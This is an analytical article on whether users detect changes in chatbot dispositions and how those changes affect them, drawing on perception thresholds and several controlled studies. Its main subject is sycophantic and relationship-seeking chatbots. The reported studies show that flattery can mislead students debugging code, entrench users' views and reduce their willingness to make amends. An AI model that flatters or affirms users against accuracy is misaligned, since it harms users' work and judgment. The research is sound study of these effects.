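Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score (MOS) and Just Noticeable Difference (JND)?*, show that such ratings can fail to detect differences some viewers see. They took clips at the point where 75% of viewers see no difference from the original and had 20 people rate them from 5 ("imperceptible") to 1 ("very annoying"). The average rating was 4.79. The two methods agreed closely, since the average would be 4.75 if a quarter of viewers gave a 4 and the rest a 5. But the ratings differed significantly from those of the original for only 10.7% of the clips. A developer who surveys 20 users and finds no significant difference could easily miss a change that a quarter of them can see.

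Setting the lowest acceptable video quality also means choosing a point on a curve. Kah and colleagues first set the minimum at a VMAF of 55, which more than half of viewers would accept from a free service. A follow-up, *An algorithm for a quality-optimized bit rate ladder generation*, raised it to 79 so that more than 90% would accept it. If versions are spaced 2 points apart, starting from the top score of 95, the first minimum requires 21 versions of every video and the second requires nine.

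Streaming companies may act on quality losses smaller than a JND. In an April 2026 post quoted by sysdesign-wiki, Netflix describes switching live streams to a new compression method. Wherever quality fell by more than about one VMAF point, a much stricter threshold than the 6-point JND, engineers gave the stream more data to make up the loss. Netflix has since revised the score. *VMAF v1* (2026), by Bampis, Li and colleagues, describes changes that make the score more sensitive to some compression flaws, so engineers can't assume that a threshold set in old points still applies. Likewise, a developer who replaced the AI grader couldn't assume that an old flattery threshold still applied.

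### When the stimulus is a rate

Anyone who watches a badly compressed clip can see its flaws. But no one can detect a rise in flattery from 5% to 10% of conversations by reading a single conversation, because either model version could have produced a flattering reply.

The best anyone could do is to keep a perfect tally. Imagine an ideal observer who recognizes every instance of the behavior, forgets nothing and has $n$ conversations with each version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate $p_1$ to $p_2$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, this observer needs about

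$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

conversations on each version. For 5% and 10%, this gives $7.85\times0.1375/0.0025$, or about 430. Somebody who has ten conversations a week would need 43 weeks with the old version and another 43 with the new one.

| Change in rate | Conversations needed on each version |
|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | 8,200 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 |
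| 20% to 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% to 28% | 440 |
| 20% to 40% | 80 |

The ideal observer doesn't follow Weber's law, because doubling a rate of 20% is much easier to detect than doubling a rate of 5%. Equal differences in points aren't equally detectable either, since a 5-point rise from 20% takes two and a half times as many conversations to detect as a 5-point rise from 5%. It would take experiments to find out whether real users follow either pattern.

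The number of conversations needed also depends on the standard of proof. In a forced choice, the observer knows that one version flatters more and only has to say which. They would be right about 75% of the time after 25 conversations with each version. An observer needs the 430 conversations to be reasonably sure that anything has changed.

Most users are further from the ideal because they don't know which behavior to watch. Someone who tracked 20 behaviors at once and kept the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% would need about 820 conversations on each version to detect the same doubling in one behavior.

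Some changes are much easier to spot than these figures suggest. If the old version never showed a behavior and the new one shows it in 5% of conversations, a user has an 80% chance of seeing it within 32 conversations, and one striking example may be enough to notice the change. The behavior may also be concentrated in one kind of request. A 5-point rise could consist entirely of praise for people's poems, so poets might notice it within days while programmers might never see it. Companies that send a model thousands of requests a day can collect 430 replies in less than a day, so they may detect a change long before any individual user.

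### Memory and gradual change

Laboratory comparisons usually put the two stimuli side by side or a few seconds apart, and Wang and colleagues let viewers replay both clips. A chatbot user typically has to compare the new version with a memory of the old one. The half-SD rule draws on a task closer to the chatbot user's, in which people judge one stimulus at a time and can distinguish seven levels. People can distinguish many more levels when they compare two stimuli directly.

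Imperfect memory can hinder detection more than a shortage of conversations. Suppose a user's recollection of how often the old version flattered them is typically off by 5 percentage points. After 430 conversations with each version, their chance of detecting the rise from 5% to 10% would be about 15% instead of 80%. Even with unlimited conversations, that chance would reach only 17%, because more experience of the new version doesn't improve their memory of the old one.

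A change is harder to detect when it happens in small steps. If five updates each raise the rate by 1 point, an ideal observer who compares each version only with the one before needs more than 8,000 conversations per version to detect any single step. Detecting the full 5-point increase by comparing the last version with the first takes 430 conversations per version.

Wang and colleagues showed that unnoticed steps can add up quickly. After finding the first JND, they used the clip at that threshold as the new reference to find the second, then repeated this to find a third. At each step, three-quarters of viewers couldn't see the change, yet the clip at the third JND was significantly worse than the original. Similarly, a chocolate maker who tests each new recipe only against the previous one could end up with a very different bar.

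The closest evidence on how people respond when quality declines as they watch comes from *Fix Your Netflix Experiment* (Janowski, Pinson and colleagues, 2026). Participants picked a film and watched it from a sofa while the system lowered the quality about every 90 seconds. When the quality disturbed them, they could get up and press a button beside the television to restore it. The researchers fitted a psychometric function for each of the 31 people whose data they kept, and defined each person's threshold as the quality at which that person had a 50% chance of pressing the button.

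These thresholds were spread almost evenly from a VMAF of about 50 to above 90. One participant never accepted anything below 91. The researchers excluded another because he never pressed the button, even when quality fell to 34. An average threshold would describe few of these people well. Perceptual thresholds can vary widely too. In *The respiratory cycle modulates distinct dynamics of affective and perceptual decision-making*, people judged the motion of a field of dots. To answer correctly 75% of the time, they needed an average of 21% of the dots to move together, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

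The film viewers' ratings also differed from their behavior. Four of them never let the quality fall below 80, but they later rated 14% to 24% of short clips below 80 as "good" or "excellent". Across all participants, how harshly people rated explained only about 14% of the variation in when they got up.

The experiment doesn't show whether the most demanding viewers needed high quality or pressed the button whenever they saw any flaw. It also has no comparison group that saw the same loss of quality all at once, so it can't show whether gradual change is harder to notice. Janowski and colleagues suggest that a future version lower the quality in much smaller steps, every 10 to 15 seconds. They also suggest adding a second button within reach of the sofa. Viewers would press this button as soon as they noticed any flaw, and the one by the television when they found the quality unacceptable.

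## Experiments on whether users notice a changed model

In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether people notice when the model behind a tool changes without warning. The tool used face recognition, not a language model. The 252 participants, recruited online, tried to identify people in portraits from the American Civil War era. For each portrait, the software ranked photos of similar faces from an archive, and the participant looked for another photo of the same person.

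Each participant did eight searches. Each search was randomly assigned either a Microsoft model from 2017 or its successor from 2021. After every search except the first, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

The two models were very different. On these portraits, average precision, which is higher when a model ranks true matches near the top, was 0.41 for the old model and 0.79 for the new one. The old model returned an average of 378 photos per search, and the new one returned 20.

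### No sensitivity to a large change

Participants judged correctly in 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons, about what guessing would give. When the model had changed, they said so 57.0% of the time. When it hadn't, they reported a change 61.6% of the time. Their sensitivity (d′), which separates real discrimination from a habit of answering "changed", was therefore

$$d'=z(0.570)-z(0.616)=0.18-0.30\approx-0.12.$$

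If the comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.24 to 0. Participants answered "different" about 59% of the time overall, and slightly more often when the model had not changed. This bias accounts for the difference Mohanty and colleagues describe, in which participants were better at identifying changes than at noticing that the model had stayed the same.

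Participants comparing two searches saw how many photos each had returned. They would probably have done very well by answering "different" whenever one list was many times longer than the other, but the counts had no significant relation to their answers. Response time didn't affect the answers either, although the researchers had slowed one of the models by 12 seconds for some participants.

Participants judged whether the model had changed by how accurate each search seemed. That impression depended heavily on whether they had found a match, and so partly on the portrait, which was nearly always new. One participant thought a new model was considering ethnic features when the model hadn't changed. Another saw the same matches twice and suspected the AI was the same, although it had changed.

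### Better ratings for a model nobody recognized

Participants also rated the accuracy of each search from −100 to 100, and the new model averaged 33.6 against 18.3 for the old one. The reported statistics imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 56 points, so the gap between the models was only 0.27 standard deviations. A gap of that size is easy to detect in averages over 2,016 searches, but in a single pair of searches, one with each model, the new model would get the higher rating only about 58% of the time. This can explain why participants rated the new model higher on average but could not say when they were using it.

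Judging whether two searches used the same model or different ones is even harder, because two searches with the same model can also seem very unequal. Suppose people answered "different" whenever their two ratings were far enough apart. With a cut-off that produced false alarms on 59% of unchanged pairs, they would report a change on 60% of changed pairs. Even if the models had differed by a full just noticeable difference, they would have reported a change on only 67%. A developer who collects ratings from thousands of users can therefore show that a new version seems better or worse to them, even if almost none of them could say that anything had changed.

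The new model also led people to spend 17 seconds less on each search and scroll through about 12 fewer photos. Merely believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to their behavior.

Participants found 62.6% of the true matches that appeared in the results with the new model and 56.1% with the old one. Precision, the share of claimed matches that were right, was about 81% with both. When the results contained no true match, participants wrongly claimed one at similar rates with both models. Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal, but the effect on participants' success is open to interpretation.

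That probably understates the benefit, because the first comparison leaves out matches that the software never returned. In the researchers' benchmark, the old model retrieved 54% of the true matches and the new one 76%. Multiplying these figures by the participants' success rates suggests that people would find about 30% of all the matches in the archive with the old model and about 48% with the new one. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that the change was important even though people didn't notice it.

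### Telling users about the change

In a second study, ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, the website the experiment was modeled on, could switch between the two models with a button. They knew which model was newer, but not how the two differed. Over two weeks, each investigated ten photos and kept a diary.

Users preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27, and both equally or together for 19. Some liked the shorter lists, others enjoyed searching through hundreds of faces, and one saw little difference.

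The volunteers knew about the change but didn't describe it accurately. One thought the new model had begun to read text on the photos, and two thought the old one paid special attention to hats. Some found the new model faster, though both took the same time to return results. Ten volunteers are too few to show how common such mistakes are.

### When the unnoticed change does harm

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates two chatbots to help them repair machine-learning programs. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each program, such as failing to shuffle the data. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes with each chatbot and worked on a different program each time.

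Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received notes on what the student seemed to misunderstand. One had instructions to be sycophantic, while the other had no such instructions and usually corrected the misunderstanding without being told to. The chatbots differed mainly when the student was wrong. In a preliminary test on questions that contained a misconception, an AI judge found the less sycophantic chatbot more accurate 68% of the time and the sycophantic one 23%. On open questions, neither had a clear advantage.

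Bo and colleagues scored the repaired programs by the share of the possible improvement each student achieved. The average was 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, the latter statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Students asked misconceived questions about equally often in both conditions and relied on the chatbots to a similar extent, but they spent far more of their time following bad advice with the sycophantic one. One student asked a misconceived question, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm the idea, and spent several more exchanges trying to make that code run.

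Afterwards, the researchers asked the students to describe any differences between the chatbots. Twelve noticed none, five mentioned something unrelated, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and seven described features of sycophancy. The paper combines the first two groups to report that 71% failed to notice the sycophancy. With only 24 students, the share who would notice no difference could plausibly be from about 31% to 69%.

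The students rated both chatbots similarly for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, but they thought their programs had improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot and that it had helped them consider more alternatives. Several attributed the difference to how they had phrased their own questions. Users who blame themselves for a bad result have no reason to complain about an update, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that an update is harmless.

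It makes sense that novices in particular would miss this kind of change, since users usually have to recognize a mistake to notice that a chatbot has failed to correct it. Experts might have spotted the problem quickly, but they would also have needed the corrections less.

The interviews are weaker evidence than the programs. No student used the same chatbot twice, so nobody knows how many would have described a difference between two identical chatbots. Participants in the photo study reported nonexistent changes more than half the time, so some of the differences the students described may have come from the change of task. The gap in performance doesn't depend on what anyone noticed, and it is large enough to be convincing despite the small sample. But it came from instructions written to produce sycophancy, and an ordinary update may have a much smaller effect.

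### A model that moves during the conversation

A model's stance can also shift within a single conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 266 people each considered one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. About a third read a fixed statement against their own view. The rest debated a GPT-4o chatbot that started on the opposite side. For half of those who debated it, the chatbot also had personal information about them, including their occupation, attitudes and the opinion they had just given.

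People who debated a chatbot for at least ten minutes changed their opinions barely more than people who only read a statement, but the chatbots' positions moved a lot. Jiang and colleagues report that participants noticed the gap between themselves and the chatbots closing, but perceived the movement as much smaller than it was.

The size of this misperception is less certain than it sounds. The researchers measured the real gap on a five-point scale and the perceived gap on a nine-point scale, so the two have to be converted before anyone can compare them:

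| Chatbot | Measured closing of the gap, as a share of the scale | Perceived closing, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44% | 29% |
| Personalized | 48% | 36% |

On this conversion, people perceived about two-thirds to three-quarters of the movement. For the personalized chatbot, the confidence interval around the perceived movement includes the measured movement. The researchers also based their measurement on output that participants never saw, having the model rate its own agreement with the topic and write a new argument after each debate. If that argument conceded more than the model had during the conversation, participants could have judged what they read quite accurately.

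The paper also concludes that people couldn't tell whether their chatbot was personalized, because the standard and personalized chatbots got similar ratings for how sycophantic they seemed (4.6 and 4.4 out of 9). But each person used only one chatbot, and nobody asked them to guess which kind it was. There may also have been little to notice, since the two chatbots' average movements differed by only 0.29 points on the five-point scale, a difference that chance could explain.

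*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) makes a similar inference. Its 53 participants talked to both a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgments and a control chatbot, and rated the two about equally likable and convincing. The paper concludes that participants weren't aware of the influence, but like an even split in preferences, similar ratings can't establish that.

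### When ratings do reveal a difference

Users sometimes react to extra sycophancy even when no one tells them about it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions, such as how much money to invest or give away. Before some decisions, they talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. Its instructions had it imitate the usual style of products like ChatGPT, and sometimes also told it to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. The extra instruction raised the share of the chatbot's arguments supporting that choice from 62% to 77%.

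Participants knew that chatbots might differ in style, but not how. They found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The ordinary version drew participants away from their first inclination when they made decisions, while the more sycophantic one hardly did.

Sample size could explain much of the contrast with the debugging study. Bo and colleagues recruited only enough students to detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a moderate dislike of the sycophantic chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann had about 10,000 conversations to compare. The tasks also differed, and someone deciding how much to give away may recognize one-sided advice more easily than a novice repairing a program. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't ask participants whether they noticed anything,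 so their experiment doesn't show how many did.

Users' ratings may also not match what a designer thinks has changed. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a pilot study of three versions of an exercise coach designed with different amounts of empathy. People could see all three as friendly and even empathetic, and the version designed to have no empathy got the best median ratings for enjoyment and satisfaction. A developer who gives a new version warmer instructions could therefore be wrong about which version users will find warmer.

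### Experiments with smaller steps

Most of these studies compare two versions, which gives at most one point on a psychometric function.

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, came closer to measuring a full curve by using five levels. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write critical, neutral, mildly supportive, sycophantic and "hyper-sycophantic" replies to people describing a conflict at work or in their private lives. When 1,003 people rated how sycophantic the replies seemed, the ratings rose with each level, most sharply between mild support and sycophancy. Trust and perceived competence peaked at the neutral or mildly supportive levels, then fell.

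The reported statistics imply that each step up in sycophancy level raised the ratings by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations on average. If people's impressions varied as much as their ratings, someone comparing two replies from neighboring levels would pick the more sycophantic one about 60% of the time. The figure could well be higher for two replies to the same story, because some of the variation came from differences between stories. But two versions of a model are likely to differ by much less than one level. An update that raises flattery by 4 percentage points leaves most replies at the same level as before.

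*From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller changes in live conversation. Sixty people used five-position sliders to adjust eight traits of a GPT-4.1 chatbot, such as decency and vibrancy. After the initial setup, they could move one slider after each exchange. Fifteen said their adjustments had little effect, even though they knew which slider they had moved and what it was supposed to do. One participant remarked that "a notch or two was not always perceptible". Others described clear changes in tone, but they may have perceived these partly because they expected them.

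None of these experiments estimates a full psychometric function, which would show how the rate of detection varies with the size of a change, for a language model's disposition. Yu and Rau tested several levels but did not measure detection. Mohanty and colleagues measured detection, but for only one size of change and in a different kind of model.

### How far the results apply to a real update

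| Experiment | People | Time with each version | Comparison in which nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohanty and colleagues | 252 | About four searches | Yes |
| Bo and colleagues | 24 | 10 to 15 minutes | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | 266 | At least 10 minutes, with one version per person | No |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,510 | Three or four chats of about 3 minutes | No |

Participants had very little time to learn how either version normally behaved. Someone who has used the same chatbot every day for a year knows how it usually responds and might notice a change that a newcomer would miss. In the photo study, people didn't get better at detecting changes over their seven comparisons, but eight searches are hardly enough to become familiar with a tool. The regular users in the diary study were already familiar with theirs, but they knew about the new model from the start. None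 of these experiments changed a familiar model without telling its users, as a silent update does.

Other features of the experiments should have made the changes easier to notice. The differences were mostly much larger than those between successive versions of a chatbot, and participants used both versions within about an hour. Mohanty and colleagues asked participants about a change after every search. In the study by Rehani and colleagues, the readers who easily told flattering chatbots from challenging ones also had no other task, whereas one student in the debugging study said they had been too absorbed in the problem to notice any difference.

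These influences work in opposite directions, so the experiments can't show what percentage of users would notice a given update. They do show that people can miss a large change, and that a missed change can still affect their work.

A developer could fill much of the gap with an A/B test on regular users. Four groups would get versions whose flattery score had moved by 0, 5, 10 or 20 points, and after a few weeks the developer would ask everyone whether the assistant had changed. The share of the 0-point group who reported a change would be the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 30%, the developer would need about 350 users in each group, or 1,400 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% in another group. Lowering the score would be safer than raising it, since more flattery might harm users, but people may not notice a fall as readily as a rise.

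## Trials that vary a disposition and measure the effect on people

A trial can show whether a change in disposition matters even if nobody notices it. Researchers randomly assign people to chatbots that show more or less of one disposition, then compare their outcomes. If they test several strengths, they can draw a dose-response curve, which relates the strength of the disposition to the size of its effect. A developer could use the curve to find how far a disposition score can move before an outcome changes by a given amount.

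Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closest to drawing one for a chatbot. They varied the chatbot's relationship-seeking, or how far it behaves like someone who wants a bond with the user. A strongly relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had its own experiences and acts as if it were personally invested in the user.

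### Setting the dose

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Kirk and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta:

$$h'=h+\lambda v.$$

Here $h$ is the original activations, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is its strength. The researchers found $v$ using nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They adjusted $v$ until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more probable and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding replies more probable.

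A system prompt would have been simpler, but users' requests can override it. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, the scores of models with system prompts shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model's scores shifted by less than 0.25 points.

In a calibration study, 297 people rated conversations at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with steering strength, and the replies stayed about equally coherent. Because the model scored lower on standard ability tests at the two extremes, the main trials used only −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Steering also raised the model's score on a sycophancy test, from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, so people who got a more relationship-seeking chatbot probably also got a more agreeable one.

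The main trials enrolled 3,534 British adults. Of these, 2,028 signed up to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, with about 400 people at each strength. Half discussed personal matters and the other half government policy. The remaining 1,506 had a single session and answered another survey about a month later.

### A month with a warmer chatbot

The main comparison is between people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot (strength 0.5 or 1) and people who used a relationship-avoiding one (−0.5 or −1). All outcomes in the table use scales from 0 to 100.

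| Outcome over four weeks | Difference | 95% confidence interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 | 3.42 to 7.46 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Feeling that it understood the user | +10.34 | p < 0.001 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.04 | p < 0.001 |
| Reliance on it | +2.71 | p = 0.042 |
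| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 | 11.67 to 17.28 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |

The interval for engagingness implies that people's average ratings had a standard deviation (SD) of about 21 points, so the 7.4-point difference is roughly a third of an SD. That is a moderate effect on how people felt about the chatbot, but they found it no more helpful. There was also no detectable effect on their health. The difference was 0.00 SD (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) on a measure of loneliness and social connection. These intervals are narrow enough to make even a small average effect over one month unlikely.

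It's harder to say whether 6 points of sadness matter. Kirk and colleagues call this outcome separation distress, but they measured it with a single statement about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over. A crude anchor is whether participants chose to spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the trial, as 44% did. Those who said goodbye had an average distress score of 65.6, against 35.9 for those who didn't, so the 6-point effect of a warmer chatbot was about a fifth of the difference between the two groups. Warmer chatbots didn't detectably raise the overall rate of goodbyes, partly because many participants also said goodbye to the coldest one.

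In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots had fallen by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen by 0.19. Sadness at the end of the week increased in every group, and the more a chatbot sought a relationship, the faster it rose. A one-session test would have exaggerated the lasting appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots and missed some of their consequences. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later on interest in AI companionship or on the belief that AI is conscious, but four weeks of conversations raised interest by 5.8 points and belief by 4.9.

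Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who became sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a signal of dependency. It appeared in 23% of participants. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person will show this pattern. "Dependency" seems too strong a word. The classification uses only the direction of each person's two trends, so it includes people whose feelings barely changed, and the average rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot.

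### From version drift to dose

The differences in the table reflect a much larger change than any ordinary update. For comparison, Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). The median model released in 2025 scored about the same as the steered Llama would at a strength of 0.28.

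In a separate test with a different AI grader, each unit of steering strength raised the score by 2.39 points. Dividing one figure by the other gives a rough rate of drift:

$$\frac{0.95}{2.39}\approx 0.40\ \text{units of strength per year}.$$

The relationship-seeking chatbots in the trial had an average strength of 0.75, and the relationship-avoiding ones had an average of −0.75. The 1.5-unit gap between them equals almost four years of drift. If the effect on sadness were linear, one year of drift would add about 1.6 points.

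However, engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort some people feel when a robot looks almost human. Trust followed a similar curve in Yu and Rau's experiment on sycophancy.

### Why one threshold can't serve for the whole curve

Suppose a developer wants to block any update that adds more than 1 point of sadness. The following invented curve has the reported peak at 0.5 and the reported 6-point difference between warm and cold chatbots:

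$$f(\lambda)=7\lambda-4\lambda^2-4\lambda^3.$$

It gives the change in sadness relative to the unsteered model. The threshold one reads off it depends on where the current version is:

| Strength of the current version | Change in strength that adds 1 point of sadness | Same change on the 10-point test |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.12 | +0.3 |
| 0 | +0.16 | +0.4 |
| 0.28 | No increase is enough | None |
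| 1 | −0.09 | −0.2 |

The developer can allow a rise of at most 0.4 points on the test for a model at 0. A model at 0.28 is so close to the peak that extra warmth could add at most 0.4 points of sadness. A year of drift would add 1.9 points to a model that started at 0, but only 0.1 to one that started at 0.28. For a model at 1, an update that makes it slightly less relationship-seeking adds to users' sadness.

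A trial of only two versions could miss the effect of relationship-seeking. On the invented curve, chatbots with relationship-seeking levels of 0 and 0.91 produce equal sadness, so researchers who compared only those two would conclude that relationship-seeking has no effect on sadness.

The developer can avoid the problem by setting the limit on the outcome instead of the score. The developer would then block an update if $f(\lambda_{\text{new}})-f(\lambda_{\text{old}})$ is more than 1 point. This requires a separate curve for each outcome, because the curves have different shapes. In the trial, belief that AI is really conscious kept increasing up to the strongest dose, so a developer who moved a model from 0.5 to 1 to make partings less sad would probably strengthen that belief.

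It also requires knowing the curve quite well, and testing five strengths doesn't locate the peak very precisely. Kirk and colleagues warn that current models are close to the dose with the greatest effect, but the median model's 0.28 is only slightly nearer to 0.5 than to 0, and its confidence interval (0.22 to 0.39) includes the midpoint. The curve may also differ for another model, or for an update that makes replies warmer without making them more sycophantic.

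### Large differences in score, small differences in ratings

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested the same four chatbots on benchmarks and with people. All four ran on GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions, and the "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement. Of the other two, one was instructed to be mildly sycophantic and the other strongly sycophantic.

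In one benchmark, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the chatbot to accept a wrong answer. The other figures in the table are average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, from people who discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the chatbots.

| | Objective | Baseline | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
| Respect, compared with the objective version | – | +0.78 | +0.81 |
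| Satisfaction, compared with the objective version | – | +0.64 | +0.52 |

The mildly sycophantic version was 44.7% accurate. Without pressure, all four versions were about equally accurate on a general knowledge test, so the instructions hadn't made the model less capable.

Users rated the objective version clearly lower than each of the others on both measures. The baseline and the strongly sycophantic version got nearly the same ratings, despite a difference of 51 points in accuracy. A developer who used these ratings as a release criterion would block an update from the baseline to the objective version, which gains 22 points of accuracy, and approve an update to the strongly sycophantic version, which loses 51.

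The similar ratings don't prove that people would be equally happy with either version. The 200 participants were split among four chatbots, which leaves about 50 per group. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, it has to be at least

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{50}}=0.56\ \text{SD}.$$

That is about a third of a point on the respect scale, so the study could easily have missed a smaller preference. The baseline also left little room for improvement, with averages of 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust. It was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time in one test, compared with 54.8% for the objective version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one.

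People may not have disliked the accuracy itself, because the objective version's instructions also told it to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of tone. A politer version might have got much better ratings while being just as accurate.

The choice of chatbot made little difference to what people thought or wrote. People changed their stated opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no detectable difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the baseline, but this difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. In a second study, 198 people revised two emails with a chatbot's advice. The final emails differed by less than 0.05 points on average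 on a 0-to-5 scale, and the confidence intervals make differences above 0.2 unlikely. However, the emails were simple complaints to a shop and a property manager, and sycophancy had a large effect on Bo and colleagues' harder debugging task.

### Taking the user's side in a conflict

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied a case where agreement could plausibly affect someone other than the user. In their live experiment, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict, such as having excluded somebody, and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight exchanges. For half of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and for the rest, as the opposite.

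In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum, in a role that the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that took either their side or the other side. The version published in *Science* (2026) reports all three experiments. Both outcomes in the table use scales from 1 to 7.

| Affirming chatbot compared with disapproving one | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
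|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller but still substantial in the live experiment, where people discussed their own lives. The reported intervals imply a difference of about 0.6 SD in how strongly people felt they were in the right and 0.26 SD in their willingness to apologize or otherwise make amends. People who had talked to the affirming chatbot also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Telling readers of the imagined conflicts that the advice came from an AI made them trust the advice less, but had no detectable effect on how much it influenced them.

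These experiments have no neutral group, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from affirmation and how much from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. A developer deciding on an update needs to separate the effects of affirmation and disapproval, because neither version of a commercial chatbot is likely to tell users that their behavior was morally unacceptable.

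Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) reported three experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. People first stated their views on a subject such as gun control, then talked to a chatbot that validated those views, one that challenged them or one without special instructions (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). Brief conversations with the validating chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while those with the chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect.

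Rathje and colleagues trace the two main effects to different features of the replies. One-sided facts made people more extreme and certain, whereas validation made the conversations more enjoyable. If that's right, a score that counts compliments could fall while the effect on people's opinions stays the same. A developer would have to check that the score measures the feature that causes the harm before setting a threshold for sycophancy.

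### A neutral comparison over three weeks

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. They made the neutral one by having a second model remove affirming language from GPT-4o's replies. Over three weeks, Americans had 12 conversations about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. A third group talked to a chatbot that challenged them, and a fourth had no chatbot. The four groups had 1,364 participants in total.

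Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot were 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring AI over friends and family for advice (0.19 SD). They were also less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 against the neutral group's 5.70 (0.20 SD). There was no detectable drop in the time they spent with other people or in their intellectual humility. Rathje and colleagues had found that sycophantic chatbots inflated people's belief that they are better than average, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect of that kind.

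A separate experiment with 1,099 people included the neutral chatbot that Cheng and colleagues' study lacked. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one did, and they weren't worse at taking that person's perspective. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because blame isn't quite the same as feeling in the right or refusing to apologize. But it makes it more likely that a good part of their effect came from the chatbot that disapproved.

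### Which outcomes moved, and at what dose

| Contrast | Exposure | Outcomes that moved | Outcomes that didn't detectably move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding (Kirk and colleagues) | Four weeks | Appeal, attachment, interest in AI companionship | Helpfulness, emotional and social health |
| Sycophantic or neutral (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Three weeks | Preferred source of advice, satisfaction with social life | Time with others, intellectual humility |
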